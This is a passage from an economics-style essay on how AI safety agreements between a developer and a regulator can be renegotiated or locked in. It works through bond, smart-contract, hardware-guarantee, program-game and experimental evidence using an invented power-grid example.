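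| 95 | No terms work | 0 | No terms work | 0 |

If the Authority expects a new Nash bargain, it signs only if the Operator's outside option will not exceed 50. Under the least-change rule, it can sign if that option will not exceed 70. If the option rises to between 70 and 90, the agreement would survive, but the Authority would regret having signed.

The Operator might demand 75, but it has reason to settle for 60 because its threat is to leave, and leaving would bring it only 60. Ligon and colleagues point out that the parties need not separate for good after a breach. They can resume on the efficient terms that give the offender the least it would accept. The other side has no reason to relax those terms, so the agreement passes Farrell and Maskin's weak test. This shows only that the parties could sustain the least-change terms, not that a strong party will accept them, especially if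 it can keep earning 60 during the talks.

The case for changing terms as little as possible also depends on at least one party disliking risk. If neither party minded fluctuations, every split between 60 and 90 would be equally efficient, so efficiency would be no reason to keep changes small. A public body that has to plan its budget and residents who live with the blackout ceiling probably prefer steady terms.

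### Concessions that outlast the threat

The least-change rule never restores the original terms just because they were the original ones. In 1993 Stephen Coate and Martin Ravallion studied a simpler arrangement in which what each side pays depends only on current circumstances, so the original terms return when the original circumstances do. The next table compares the two rules as the Operator's position weakens again, with each party assuming that its present outside option will last.

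| Stage | Outside options (Operator, Authority) | Operator shares both accept | Least change | Original terms where possible | New Nash bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 20, 20 | 20 to 70 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Control room closes | 60, 10 | 60 to 90 | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| A rival enters | 40, 30 | 40 to 70 | 60 | 45 | 55 |
| Authority reopens a control room | 40, 45 | 40 to 55 | 55 | 45 | 47.5 |

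When the rival enters, the Operator keeps its 60 although it could now get only 40 elsewhere. The Authority can still benefit from this arrangement because, if both sides know that the Operator's strength may be temporary, the Operator will accept a smaller increase in return for keeping it longer.

Kocherlakota proved in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment* that if two people can sustain some fully efficient arrangement, every efficient agreement between them eventually settles into a fully efficient one. In the grid example, suppose the options only alternated between 60 for the Operator and 10 for the Authority, and 40 for the Operator and 30 for the Authority. The Operator's share would reach 60 and stay there, because 60 is acceptable in both situations. Once the Authority can reopen a control room, no single share is acceptable at every stage, so the Operator's share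 moves back and forth between 55 and 60.

Once the Operator's threat has reset the terms to 60, its original share no longer matters, whether it was 45 or 30. An Authority that won a very strict ceiling at signing would therefore keep none of that advantage.

### How well the rule fits real villages

Ligon and colleagues tested the rule on three farming villages in southern India. Robert Townsend had found that villagers there shared risk well but not fully, since a household's consumption still rose and fell with its own income. Limited commitment might explain this, because a household with a good harvest may prefer to keep it rather than share it.

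In their example, two households each normally earn 100 a year, and each has a 10% chance every year of losing half its income. With full insurance, a household that escapes a loss would give 25 to one that does not. The households can sustain this if the discount factor δ is above about 0.965, and below about 0.855 they can't insure each other at all. Solving the example for δ = 0.95 gives a transfer of 23.5, and the recipient then pays back 2 in each normal year. The payments resemble a loan, except that if the borrower suffers another loss, it gets the same help again and the old debt disappears.

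The test covered 34, 36 and 36 households from 1976 to 1981. The table shows the correlation between the consumption each model predicted and what households actually consumed, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Aurepalle | Shirapur | Kanzara |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0.659 | 0.491 | 0.592 |
| Full insurance | 0.600 | 0.574 | 0.685 |
| Limited commitment, original terms where possible | 0.731 | 0.590 | 0.745 |
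| Limited commitment, least change | 0.734 | 0.616 | 0.756 |

Limited commitment clearly improves on full insurance. The evidence that history matters is much weaker, since the least-change rule does only slightly better than the version that returns to the original terms.

A second fit of the model, to changes in each household's share of consumption, did better on the puzzle Townsend had raised. When a household's share of village income changed, its share of consumption changed by about 28% as much in Aurepalle, 12% in Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara. The model predicted about 12.5%, 12.5% and 13%, which is close in Shirapur and Kanzara but less than half the actual response in Aurepalle. Its remaining errors were almost unrelated to income. But it predicted far more inequality than existed, and the version that came closer on inequality predicted almost no response to income. The estimates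 also left out saving, although Aurepalle's households earned between 1.6 and 2.9 times what they consumed in those years.

*Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited* finds that if a whole village insures itself as one group, the model predicts, contrary to the data, that consumption responds more to gains in income than to losses. The model fits better if villagers form much smaller groups. For wages, a survey by Thomas and Worrall reports considerable empirical support for the case in which only one side is unable to commit.

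A farmer who gives grain this year expects to need some later, and that expectation keeps the arrangement going. The analogy to an AI agreement is weaker because a developer whose options only ever improve has much less use for insurance, so the least-change rule would keep raising its share until the other parties had nothing left to concede.

### When no terms are enough

The grid example reaches that point when the Operator's outside option is 95 and the Authority's is 10. They can get 105 in total by parting and only 100 by staying, so any share the Operator accepts leaves the Authority with at most 5. Judged by their own payoffs, they are right to part, but those payoffs leave out other people who benefit from the shared ceiling. The Authority ends up with 10, or nothing if it pays to close its control room, and would have had 20 if it had never signed.

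A party that sees this coming may prefer to act while it is still strong. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains preventive war this way. Fighting destroys value, so some peaceful division always exists that both states would prefer, but a rising state cannot commit to honouring that division once it is stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks to avoid the worse peace it would otherwise have to accept, even if it does not fear a later attack.

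Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 each year, with a discount factor δ of 0.9, and the winner of a war takes all of it from then on. War would cost the declining state 2. The rising state has a 40% chance of winning today, so the declining state can get 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 by attacking now. If the rising state's chance jumps to 58% next year, it will then offer the declining state only what that state could get by fighting at those odds, which is 0.42 × 10 − 2 = 2.2. Even if the rising state hands over the entire prize this year, the declining state gets only 1 + 0.9 × 2.2 = 2.98 from peace, which is less than 4, so it attacks.

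If the same rise takes three years, war is avoidable. The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows Fearon's model, in which the rising state makes demands and the other state either accepts or goes to war.

| Year | Rising state's chance of winning | Declining state's share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 94% |
| 2 | 46% | 88% |
| 3 | 52% | 82% |
| 4 onwards | 58% | 22% |

The declining state's shares are again worth 4 in total, so it has no reason to attack. It collects most of the prize while it can still threaten war, then gives up, in a single step, nearly everything it was going to lose.

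Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in studies of coups, civil wars and preventive wars. Each party can lock in a payoff by using force or something like it. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising party can lock in grows in one period by more than the surplus from staying at peace.

Regulators have milder options than war, such as nationalisation. Suppose the grid agreement earns 50 this year and 50 next year. If the Authority nationalised the system now, it would get 60 and the Operator would get 30 in compensation, so keeping the agreement yields a surplus of 10. Next year the Operator will be able to get 45 elsewhere, so the most it can credibly offer the Authority is all 50 this year and 5 next year. That total of 55 is less than 60, so the Authority nationalises and the two together lose the surplus. What the Operator can get without the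 agreement rises by 15, from 30 to 45, which is more than the surplus of 10.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing towards superintelligence and concludes that the risk of a pre-emptive war is significant. For that conclusion to hold, the lagging state must see the shift coming and believe that an attack would stop it. Destroying a data centre might only delay a rival that has copies of its model weights elsewhere, and a short delay is worth less than victory in Fearon's model, where the winner keeps the prize for good. Powell also describes a separate route to war, in which deterring an attack year after year costs more than trying to remove the threat once. An AI agreement that required expensive monitoring indefinitely could tempt a party to attack for the same reason.

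### How fast outside options might move

Measures of what an AI model can do are only indirect evidence of how fast its owner's bargaining position changes, because the owner's outside option depends on what it could earn or achieve without this partner. Dalrymple's admission that frontier models had improved faster than he expected is a reason to doubt any schedule fixed in advance, but we can't infer the speed of that change from it.

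Suppose the Operator's option starts at 20 and grows at a constant percentage rate, while the total stays at 100 and the Authority's option stays at 10. The original terms hold until the Operator's option passes 45, and the agreement ends when it passes 90. If the option doubles every year, the first concession comes after 14 months and the end after 26. If it doubles every six months, they come after 7 and 13 months. In both cases, the agreement ends exactly one doubling time after the first concession. Gan's model of a pause between two countries also has an expiry date, for the related reason that secret projects get faster.

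The calculation is pessimistic because it ignores that better AI may also raise what the parties earn together. If that total grew as fast as the Operator's outside option, the original terms would continue to keep the Operator in the agreement. The agreement is at risk when the Operator's progress is worth more outside the partnership than inside it.

If open-weight models follow the best proprietary systems with a short lag, the Authority's outside option rises too, which protects it from a one-sided deal but also shrinks the surplus. With outside options of 70 and 40, the Authority is much safer than with 95 and 10, but there is still no agreement. A lag measured on benchmarks also wouldn't show how long the Authority needs to switch to an open-weight model.

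### Keeping the growing party in

**Sharing the gains** works if the Operator's new capability makes the joint project more valuable. If the Operator could get 95 by leaving and the Authority could get 10, the agreement survives once the project is worth at least 105. At 110, the Operator takes 95 and the Authority takes 15. This keeps the Authority from leaving, but the Authority nets only 5 from having signed, so it would have needed an advance payment of at least 15 to sign.

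The growing party may also have reason to slow its own growth. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, because this may avert an attack, and he interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" this way. If an Operator expects to reach 95, the Authority refuses to sign and the Operator gets 20. If the Operator licenses its system to a rival at the start, so that its option can't pass 60, the Authority signs and the Operator gets 60. The limit must be visible and hard to undo. Between governments, it must also cover competitors outside the agreement, or one of them may take the lead.

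Another approach is to let the shift happen and pay the declining party early, as in the table of shares above. Suppose the grid earns 50 in each of two years, but in the second year the Operator could get 47.5 alone and the Authority 5, so they will separate after one year. If the Authority takes 25 of the first year's earnings, it gets 30 over the two years, or 20 after its costs, and the Operator gets 72.5. Any larger first-year share makes signing worthwhile for the Authority. A short agreement with a planned end can therefore be better than none, as long as the Authority has a safe fallback when it ends. Handing over the grid district by district, as Thomas and Worrall's 1994 model of investment suggests, would slow the loss of that fallback.

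An exit penalty directly lowers the value of leaving. If the Operator's outside option is 60 and it would lose 15 by leaving, then leaving is worth 45 and the original terms survive. When the outside options are 95 for the Operator and 10 for the Authority, the effect depends on who receives the money. If the Operator must pay the Authority an exit fee of 20, separating gives the Operator 75 and the Authority 30. They still separate because their combined total is still 105, but the Authority recovers its costs. A penalty of 5 that nobody receives would keep them together at 90 and 10, leaving the pair 5 worse off than if they had separated without the penalty. That might still be worthwhile if the public gained more than 5 from keeping the shared ceiling.

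The penalty could be a bond that the Operator deposits in advance. Ligon and colleagues discuss households that in effect post bonds with their neighbours, and warn that stored wealth can instead make leaving more attractive if its owner can take it along. A bond of fixed size also becomes too small as the Operator grows. Holding the original terms takes a bond of 15 when the Operator's option is 60 and 35 when it is 80, so the Operator would have to keep adding to the deposit, and it could refuse each addition.

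## Can software or hardware prevent renegotiation?

The Operator can refuse to top up a bond because it needs the agreement less by the time the payment is due. At the signing, while both still want the deal, the parties could instead set up a machine that neither can switch off afterwards. They already plan to have a verifier check the AI, so they may hope that the verifier will protect the bargain too.

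A verifier shows only that a given policy meets a given specification within a given world model. If someone changes the ceiling from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the verifier will check the AI against the new number, and the new certificate will be just as valid. The bargain's safety therefore depends on the rule about who may replace the specification.

If the specification can be replaced only by the two parties together, they can loosen the ceiling whenever they both sign, whatever the people who live with the blackouts think. The Operator can also withhold its data or engineers until the Authority signs. If the Authority holds out, the Operator can build a second system that the specification doesn't cover and move its business there, even if a lock stops the parties from signing a looser ceiling.

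### Fines that nobody can cancel

Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey showed that some contracts can protect investment by controlling how the parties renegotiate. This works only if the parties follow the procedure. Holden and Malani (2019) propose using software to enforce it in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, which Cambridge University Press published as a book in 2021. A blockchain is a ledger kept by many computers, none of which can rewrite it alone. A smart contract is a program that carries out transactions on such a ledger when its conditions are met.

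Holden and Malani illustrate hold-up with invented numbers for Apple, which buys phone glass, and Corning, which makes it. Apple can spend 5 to raise the value of the glass from 32 to 40, and Corning can spend 5 to cut its production cost from 16 to 10. If both invest, their total gain is 20 after subtracting the investments. But if they split the gains evenly afterwards, Apple gets back only 4 of its 5 and Corning only 3, so neither invests and the total gain is 16.

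Under the remedy, Corning can always insist on a default trade, in which it supplies the glass with probability 5/6 for a price of 23⅓. Apple may make one offer, and Corning either accepts it or takes the default. The default gives Corning 23⅓ − 8⅓ − 5 = 10 if it invests and 23⅓ − 13⅓ = 10 if it doesn't, so a slightly higher probability of trade would make it invest. Apple offers Corning no more than the default is worth and keeps everything else, including the full 8 from its own investment, so Apple invests too.

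This fails if Apple can make a second offer after Corning rejects the first. The contract could fine Apple for doing so, but courts often refuse to enforce penalties larger than the actual loss. If the fine goes to an outsider, Apple and Corning would both prefer to ignore it and share the money. In Holden and Malani's version, the smart contract pays the fine from Apple's account to strangers as soon as it detects a second offer or a refusal to honour the default. Neither the firms nor a court can reverse the payment.

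The same device could fix the price clause for the grid, which failed because the Operator could refuse the Authority's price and then bargain for a lower one. Continuing to run is worth only 20 to the two parties together. If any later deal over the same event triggered a fine of more than 20, they would have no reason to make one, and the Operator would pay the original price.

But the fine would also prevent them from correcting an honest misjudgment. Suppose the Authority thinks running on is worth 30 to the Operator when it is worth 25. The Authority asks for 29, the Operator refuses, and the AI stays off. Renegotiating would have recovered a joint gain of 15. Holden and Malani acknowledge this weakness. Their mechanism assumes that both sides know the same values and costs and know that they agree on them. Holden, Aghion and others showed that even a tiny disagreement can bring back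 underinvestment. This may be partly why such procedures are rare.

The program must also detect any new bargain. Holden and Malani suggest giving it access to both firms' accounts and messages, but they concede that it can't detect what employees say in person. The firms could also hide a concession in a separate contract, so the program would have to monitor their later trades as well, and might penalise honest ones. An Operator and an Authority deal with each other constantly over permits, tariffs and repairs, and they could trade a favour in any of these for a looser ceiling.

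Holden and Malani list other limits. The fine works only if the party has enough money to pay it, and a draft offer sent by accident would count as the real one. They think a government could ban such contracts but is unlikely to, partly because the commitment hurts no outsiders. That may be true of phone glass, but much of the harm from a badly chosen blackout ceiling falls on outsiders. A public body could also hardly sign a contract designed to be beyond the reach of its own courts. Malani advised a blockchain company, and both authors had consulted for a startup in the field, though they say neither role affects their argument.

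### Chips that need several signatures

Hardware might be able to prevent a change that a fine would only make expensive. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a security system for AI chips, based on an idea of Dalrymple's. ARIA commissioned the work. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This guarantee processor could prove facts about how the owner used the chip, such as that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing the details. It could also block computations that break the rules.

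In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss who should be able to change the rules a chip enforces. In their basic design, every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign each update. An update expires after a set time, such as three months, and the chip then locks unless its owner has installed a newer one. This stops owners from staying on old rules. If the approvers can't agree on a new update, some of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one, so no single approver can make the chips lock by refusing to sign.

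The extension matters a great deal for hold-up. Suppose the grid's AI runs on such chips, with the Operator and the Authority as the only approvers. If the AI stops whenever they fail to agree, then after the control room has closed, the Operator's outside option is 60 and the Authority's is 10, and bargaining gives the Operator 75. If either party can extend the current rules alone, the split stays at 45 and 55 when one refuses to sign, so neither can get a larger share by refusing. However, the Operator could keep extending a ceiling that new evidence had shown to be dangerous.

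Requiring more signatures for an extension would prevent that, but it would also let a smaller group threaten to lock everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this power, because it would give the group leverage to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits. Requiring everyone's consent to new rules also has a drawback, since the approver least worried about a risk decides whether the system restricts it. The main alternative is voting. If an update needs seven votes out of ten, a state needs at least four votes to block it alone, so Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto.

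The parties might want to make one clause permanent, so that no later update could change it. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. It would require a formal language for defining which rules are forbidden, and a bottom layer of software that nobody could ever correct. Even if it were possible, the people with the power to set the rules might not choose to limit themselves.

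Hardware can slow a party's exit but probably can't prevent it. A state with its own chip factories could start making chips without the enclosure, though this would take time and give the others a chance to react. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of a race between two blocs to suggest that both would stay if winning the race was worth only about one and a half times as much as the present balance of power, leaving first gave at most a 75% chance of winning, and a race had at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, leaving is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01, against 1 for staying, so these figures are close to the break-even point. A catastrophe worse than losing would favour staying.

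They also conclude that chips that only verify compliance would probably make an agreement more stable than chips that enforce the rules. If every chip enforces the rules and one side secretly removes the restrictions from its own chips, the other side's chips stay restricted while it looks for a way to respond. If the chips only report what their owners do, the other side can abandon the agreement as soon as it detects the breach, so each side has less to gain by leaving first.

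In April 2025 the full system was still a proposal. Some AI chips already offered confidential computing, which encrypts data in use and lets a chip prove certain facts about itself, but it didn't yet cover workloads spread across several chips. Researchers had used it to prototype tests that kept the model secret from the tester and the test secret from the developer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers options ranging from software changes to new hardware. Petrie and colleagues warn that strong physical security and good verification methods could take several years to develop, and that early versions might have to compromise on both.

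### Programs that read each other

Commitment may be easier when each party hands its decisions to a program that the others can read. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that such programs can cooperate even in a game played only once. In the compliance game, North could submit a program that complies if South's program is an exact copy of it and cheats otherwise. South gets 2 by submitting a copy and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so both comply without any threat about future years. However, even a harmless difference between the two programs would make both cheat.

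*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that can renegotiate. Each player writes a default program and a renegotiation function, which takes the outcome the defaults would produce and returns one that is better for the players. If all the functions return the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they play their defaults.

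Suppose the Operator's default program demands a net 60 from the grid and the Authority's demands 45. Together these exceed the 90 available after costs, so the defaults end in no deal and each party gets 20. If both renegotiation functions replace that outcome with 45 each, both parties get 45. If the Operator's function instead returns 55 and 35, the functions don't match, and both parties are left with 20.

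Programs like these allow renegotiation only by consent, but each party's consent is judged against the defaults. After the control room has closed, the Operator could submit a default program that leaves the agreement, giving itself 60 and the Authority 10. Any improvement has to start from there, and an equal split of the remaining 30 again gives the Operator 75. The programs would protect the Authority only if the Operator had chosen its default before the closure and couldn't replace it afterwards.

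Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner voluntarily places its chips under rules it can't revoke for a fixed time, and can prove this to others. An Operator might be able to use such a commitment to bind itself to a program that keeps the original terms. No source describes this combination, and the Operator would have to let its partner see how it bargains, which it may not want to do.

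### Hostages, trustees, courts and reputation

People had ways to hold each other to agreements long before they had computers. In 1983 Oliver Williamson compared one of these to an exchange of hostages, in which each trading partner can give the other something that it will lose if it breaks the deal, such as a deposit or an investment that is useless without the partner. A hostage makes cheating less attractive, compensates the victim and may show that its giver intends to stay in the deal. It works best if the giver values it highly and the holder doesn't, because a holder who values it may look for an excuse to keep it. For example, an Authority that could keep the Operator's bond after any breach would have a reason to find breaches.

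An escrow agent solves part of that problem by holding the bond for both sides, but it must release the money if they both ask. An independent trustee can have more power. The parties could require the trustee's signature on every amendment, and tell it to refuse any amendment that follows a threat or loosens the ceiling without new evidence. The trustee could then block a change that both parties want. But such a trustee is hard to find. Petrie and colleagues propose hardware partly because they think it extremely hard to find a third party that all the major powers would trust to enforce rules on them.

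Courts deliberately leave the parties to a contract free to change it. Holden and Malani report that American courts don't enforce clauses that forbid all later changes. Courts may refuse to enforce a change that one side extracted by an improper threat, and they tend to uphold one that responds to unforeseen circumstances, but it can be hard to tell which kind a change is. In a well-known case, a cannery company hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 each for the season plus two cents a salmon. Once in Alaska, the fishermen refused to work for less than $100 plus the two cents, and the company agreed. A district court upheld the new terms, but an appeals court struck them down in 1902. Later research found evidence on both sides. The fishermen may reasonably have thought their nets were inadequate, but they had also met crews who earned twice as much.

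Reputation depends on outsiders being able to tell whether the Operator used a threat. If a court can't tell, the Operator's future customers may not be able to either. *Smart contracts and transaction costs* adds that reputation may work poorly among parties to smart contracts because they can use pseudonyms. That is less of a concern for a public authority and a licensed company.

| Device | Change by consent | Change under pressure | Exit |
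|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Collateral or hostages | Not blocked, since the parties can return them | Threats to leave weaken, up to the value at risk | More expensive |
| Escrow | Not blocked, since the agent follows joint instructions | Only the money held is safe | More expensive, if the leaver forfeits the money |
| Independent trustee | Blocked, if the trustee may refuse | Blocked for decisions the trustee controls | Not blocked |
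| Courts | Not blocked | Blocked if the victim can prove it | More expensive, through damages |
| Reputation | Not blocked | Discouraged if outsiders can recognise it | Discouraged |
| Smart contract with fines | Blocked if the program detects it | Blocked if the program detects it | More expensive, up to the money available |
| Chips that need joint signatures | Not blocked | One-sided changes blocked, threats not | Slower |
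| Programs that read each other | Only improvements on the defaults allowed | Not blocked if the default contains the threat | Not blocked |

Several mechanisms together can cover more than any one alone. The Authority might want chips that keep the old ceiling in force during disputes, a trustee who must approve any higher ceiling, and a bond that makes leaving expensive, but none of these forces the Operator to keep supplying engineers.

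### What a lock costs

Holden and Malani advise parties to rule out all renegotiation only if they expect hold-up to cost more than inflexibility. In the grid example, the Authority won't sign because it fears hold-up, which costs the parties 50. Suppose a lock would persuade it to sign, but a mistake in the specification would then cost them 200. If the chance of a mistake is 10%, the expected cost is 20 and the lock is worthwhile. At 30% it is 60, and they would do better with no deal. But an advance payment of 5 from the Operator would also persuade the Authority to sign, without a lock. The case for a lock is therefore strongest when the parties can't pay each other, as with rival governments. The calculation also leaves out harm to the public from a mistake.

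A safety specification is likely to contain mistakes because it sets rules for technology that nobody yet fully understands. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions of the chips' software should expire after perhaps a month, so that developers can fix faults. Later versions could last longer, unless AI is changing so fast that the rules need frequent revision.

Hart and Moore's work gives another reason to leave some room for renegotiation, since their looser contract allowed worthwhile trades that the tight one prevented. But in a 2008 paper they argued that when a contract leaves the outcome open, each side may feel entitled to the best result it allows, and a disappointed party may do its job grudgingly. A rigid contract avoids this problem but serves the parties badly when conditions change.

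Software or hardware could also make changes easier in one direction. Aarne and Petrie discuss a ratchet that only lets rules become looser, which would protect chip owners from abusive updates, but they think it is often unsuitable because new evidence may call for new restrictions. The parties to a safety agreement might prefer the reverse, where either could tighten the ceiling alone but both would have to agree to loosen it. That would expose the Operator to hold-up. If it had sunk its own money into the grid and could get only 20 elsewhere, the Authority could tighten the ceiling until the Operator's share fell from 45 to just over 20.

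Fixed-term commitments limit both dangers. Petrie and colleagues suggest that parties renew their commitments before they expire, so that the others have warning if one party means to leave. If the parties commit for a year and renew every six months, each always has at least six months' notice, and a mistaken limit lasts at most a year. The right term depends on how long the weaker party needs to prepare. If the Authority would need two years to reopen its control room, the commitment must always have at least two years left, and a mistaken ceiling could last just as long. The parties could agree to release each other early, but the Operator could then pressure the Authority to agree.

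## How do people and AI agents renegotiate in experiments?

Locks, bonds and trustees are worth using only if parties would otherwise exploit each other, as the theory of hold-up assumes. Experimenters can test that assumption by letting one volunteer put real money into a deal, with no way to get it back, and observing what the other does.

### Promises, threats and a sunk 60 kronor

Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, studied 103 pairs of students in Stockholm. In each pair, the seller could spend 60 kronor (about $8) to create 100 kronor, and the buyer then proposed how to divide the 100. If the seller refused the offer, neither got any of the 100 and the seller lost the 60. Each pair played once, anonymously.

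When nobody could send a message, 35% of sellers invested. If buyers and sellers cared only about money, no seller would invest, because sellers would accept any positive offer and buyers would therefore offer almost nothing. In another version, the seller sent a written message along with the decision to invest, and in a third, the buyer wrote one before that decision.

| | No messages | Seller writes | Buyer writes |
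|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Sellers who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer to the seller | 49 | 63 | 70 |
| Average profit of sellers who invested | −13 | −6 | +9 |

The difference between 35% and 53% could be chance, but the difference between 35% and 64% probably isn't. Even without messages, the most common offer was 80, which repaid the seller's sunk cost of 60 and split the remaining 40 equally. So some buyers took account of a cost that, in theory, they should ignore.

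Promises worked better than threats. Ten buyers won an investment after explicitly promising to pay 70 or 80, and all ten paid what they had promised. Nine sellers threatened to refuse anything below a stated amount. Five buyers offered less, and four of those sellers gave in, including one who had demanded at least 80 and accepted 30.

Ellingsen and Johannesson explain this by assuming that people dislike both unequal outcomes and breaking their word. Suppose a seller has threatened to refuse anything below 80 and the buyer offers 50. Accepting leaves the seller down 10 and the buyer up 50, a gap of 60. Refusing leaves the seller down 60 and the buyer at zero, again a gap of 60. So refusing costs the seller 50 and makes the outcome no fairer. A buyer's sense of fairness, by contrast, makes it easier to keep a promise of a fair split. In *Why do people keep their promises*, Vanberg (2008)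 concludes that people value keeping promises for its own sake, not only because the other person expects it.

The sellers who invested were still too optimistic. If fair buyers pay 80 and selfish ones pay almost nothing, a seller who invests gains 20 from a fair buyer and loses about 60 to a selfish one, so investing is profitable on average only if less than a quarter of buyers are selfish. Estimates from other experiments put that share at about 30%.

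In *Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (2004), a companion experiment by the same two economists, both sides named their shares of the money at the same time. Investment was low without communication, and messages from one side improved coordination but did not make it perfect. In other laboratory experiments, partners showed much less goodwill and took all the extra value that an investment created.

In the grid example, the Authority is the seller and the Operator is the buyer. These results suggest that a clear promise from the Operator before the control room closes matters more than any threat the Authority makes afterwards.

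### Do contracts help if the parties can rewrite them?

Che and Hausch showed that a contract is useless for investments that benefit the other party if the parties can't rule out renegotiation. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, tested this kind of investment with 960 participants. Option contracts significantly increased investment compared with no contract. They suggest that the contract may have become a reference point, Hart and Moore's term for the standard by which parties decide whether they have been short-changed.

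### Paying to do a worse job

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the idea with 328 students in Zurich. A buyer wanted a product worth 140. The seller's cost had an 80% chance of being 20 and a 20% chance of being 80. Before anyone knew the cost, the buyer chose between a rigid contract with a single price and a flexible one with a range of prices up to 140, from which the buyer would later pick. Two sellers then competed for the contract in an auction, which set the single price or the bottom of the range.

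After learning the price, the seller could spend 5 to spoil the product, which cut its value to the buyer from 140 to 100. A seller who cared only about money would never do this. If no seller did, the buyer would earn more on average with the flexible contract (93) than with the rigid one (86). When the cost was low, competition would push the price down to 35 under either contract, and the buyer would earn 105. When the cost was high, the flexible contract would allow a price of 95 and earn the buyer 45, while the rigid one would prevent the trade and leave the buyer with an outside option of 10.

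| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when the cost was low | 41 | 51 |
| Unspoiled products when the cost was low | 94% | 75% |
| Unspoiled products when the cost was high | No trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers earned more under flexible contracts but spoiled the product much more often. Hart and Moore's idea can explain this, because a range of prices lets the seller hope for a higher one. A dislike of inequality can't, since rigid contracts divided the gains more unequally. Fehr and colleagues then lowered the top of the range to 95, which left the buyer only one possible price when the cost was high. The share of unspoiled products in those cases rose from 70% to 95%, even though sellers were paid slightly less.

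The source of the terms also affected behaviour. In another version, the computer drew the prices at random from the earlier auction results. Under rigid contracts, the share of unspoiled products fell from 94% to 84%, although the prices were the same.

By analogy, suppose a safety specification let the Authority choose each year's blackout ceiling from a range between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500. An Operator that had hoped for 1 in 500 but got a stricter ceiling might put less effort into improving the world model, and a verifier would not notice the reduced effort.

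Fehr and colleagues ruled out renegotiation in that experiment. They allowed it in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2015), which drew on 692 students, including those from the earlier baseline sessions. In one version, the buyer alone could replace the contract after learning the cost. Rigid contracts kept their advantage. When the cost was low, sellers spoiled the product in 6% of cases, the same rate as when revision was impossible. When the cost was high, buyers revised 80% of the rigid contracts and raised the price enough for the trade to go ahead. Rigid contracts then earned buyers 85.4 on average, against 80.8 for flexible ones.

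This qualifies the claim, from the theory of renegotiation-proof contracts, that parties lose nothing by writing any change they foresee into the original agreement. In the experiment, writing the flexibility in from the start made sellers feel entitled to more even when no change was needed. Signing simple terms and revising them when necessary worked better. However, if a buyer used a revision to push the price below the agreed one, sellers often retaliated by spoiling the product. Sellers could easily tell a revision that helped both sides from one made at their expense, though in this simple setting everyone could see the seller's cost.

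Buyers could also reduce resentment by saying in advance what they planned to pay. In a version with non-binding announcements, spoiling under flexible contracts fell from 23% to 12% when the cost was low, but Fehr and colleagues found that flexible contracts were still no more profitable than rigid ones. *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012) describes an experiment by Brandts, Charness and Ellman in which buyers and sellers could talk freely. Flexible contracts were much more efficient there, so the advantage of rigid terms may depend on how well the parties can explain themselves.

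### Asking for more than the signed price

Bartling and Schmidt studied renegotiation directly, in an experiment with 188 students in Munich. A seller agreed to deliver a good on Wednesday for a fixed price. If another day turned out to be the right one, the good was worth 100 to the buyer on that day but only 50 on Wednesday. The seller could then offer to change the day for an extra charge. If the buyer refused, the original contract stood.

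For comparison, other pairs bargained without a prior contract but with the same payoffs, including what each side would get if the talks failed. In both cases, a seller who cared only about money would ask for almost the full 50, because the buyer would rather pay 49 than get the good on the wrong day.

Sellers who had signed a contract asked for 14.9 on average to change the day, while those without a contract asked for 27.0. The published version, *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations*, reports the same 45% gap. Sellers with a contract changed the day for free in 21% of cases, compared with 9% for those without one. Buyers with a contract were also less tolerant of charges, refusing 10 of 171 charges of 25 or less, compared with 1 of 77 when there was no contract.

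If a signed agreement reduced the Operator's demand in the grid example by as much as in the Munich experiment, the Operator would ask for 16.5 more than its original 45 instead of 30 more. The Authority would net 28.5 and sign. But the Munich students bargained with the original contract as the fallback, so nobody could threaten to leave. An Operator with an outside option of 60 can make that threat, and the experiment doesn't show whether a signature would restrain it. The result is more relevant to a specification that keeps the signed terms in force during a dispute.

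When two sellers competed for the contract, the initial price fell from 64.3 to 24.8, but the average extra charge rose from 14.9 to about 35. Buyers who needed a change of day lost about half of what competition had saved them. An Authority that used competing bids to force a very strict ceiling on the Operator might similarly face tougher demands when it needed a patch.

Bartling and Schmidt found no evidence for Hart and Moore's prediction that competition makes a contract a stronger reference point, a prediction that Fehr and colleagues had appeared to confirm. The results may differ because the random draw in the Zurich experiment removed both the competition and the sellers' agreement to the price. If agreement is what matters, the parties to a safety specification would gain more from a real chance to accept or refuse the terms than from an auction.

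### Talking after someone has cheated

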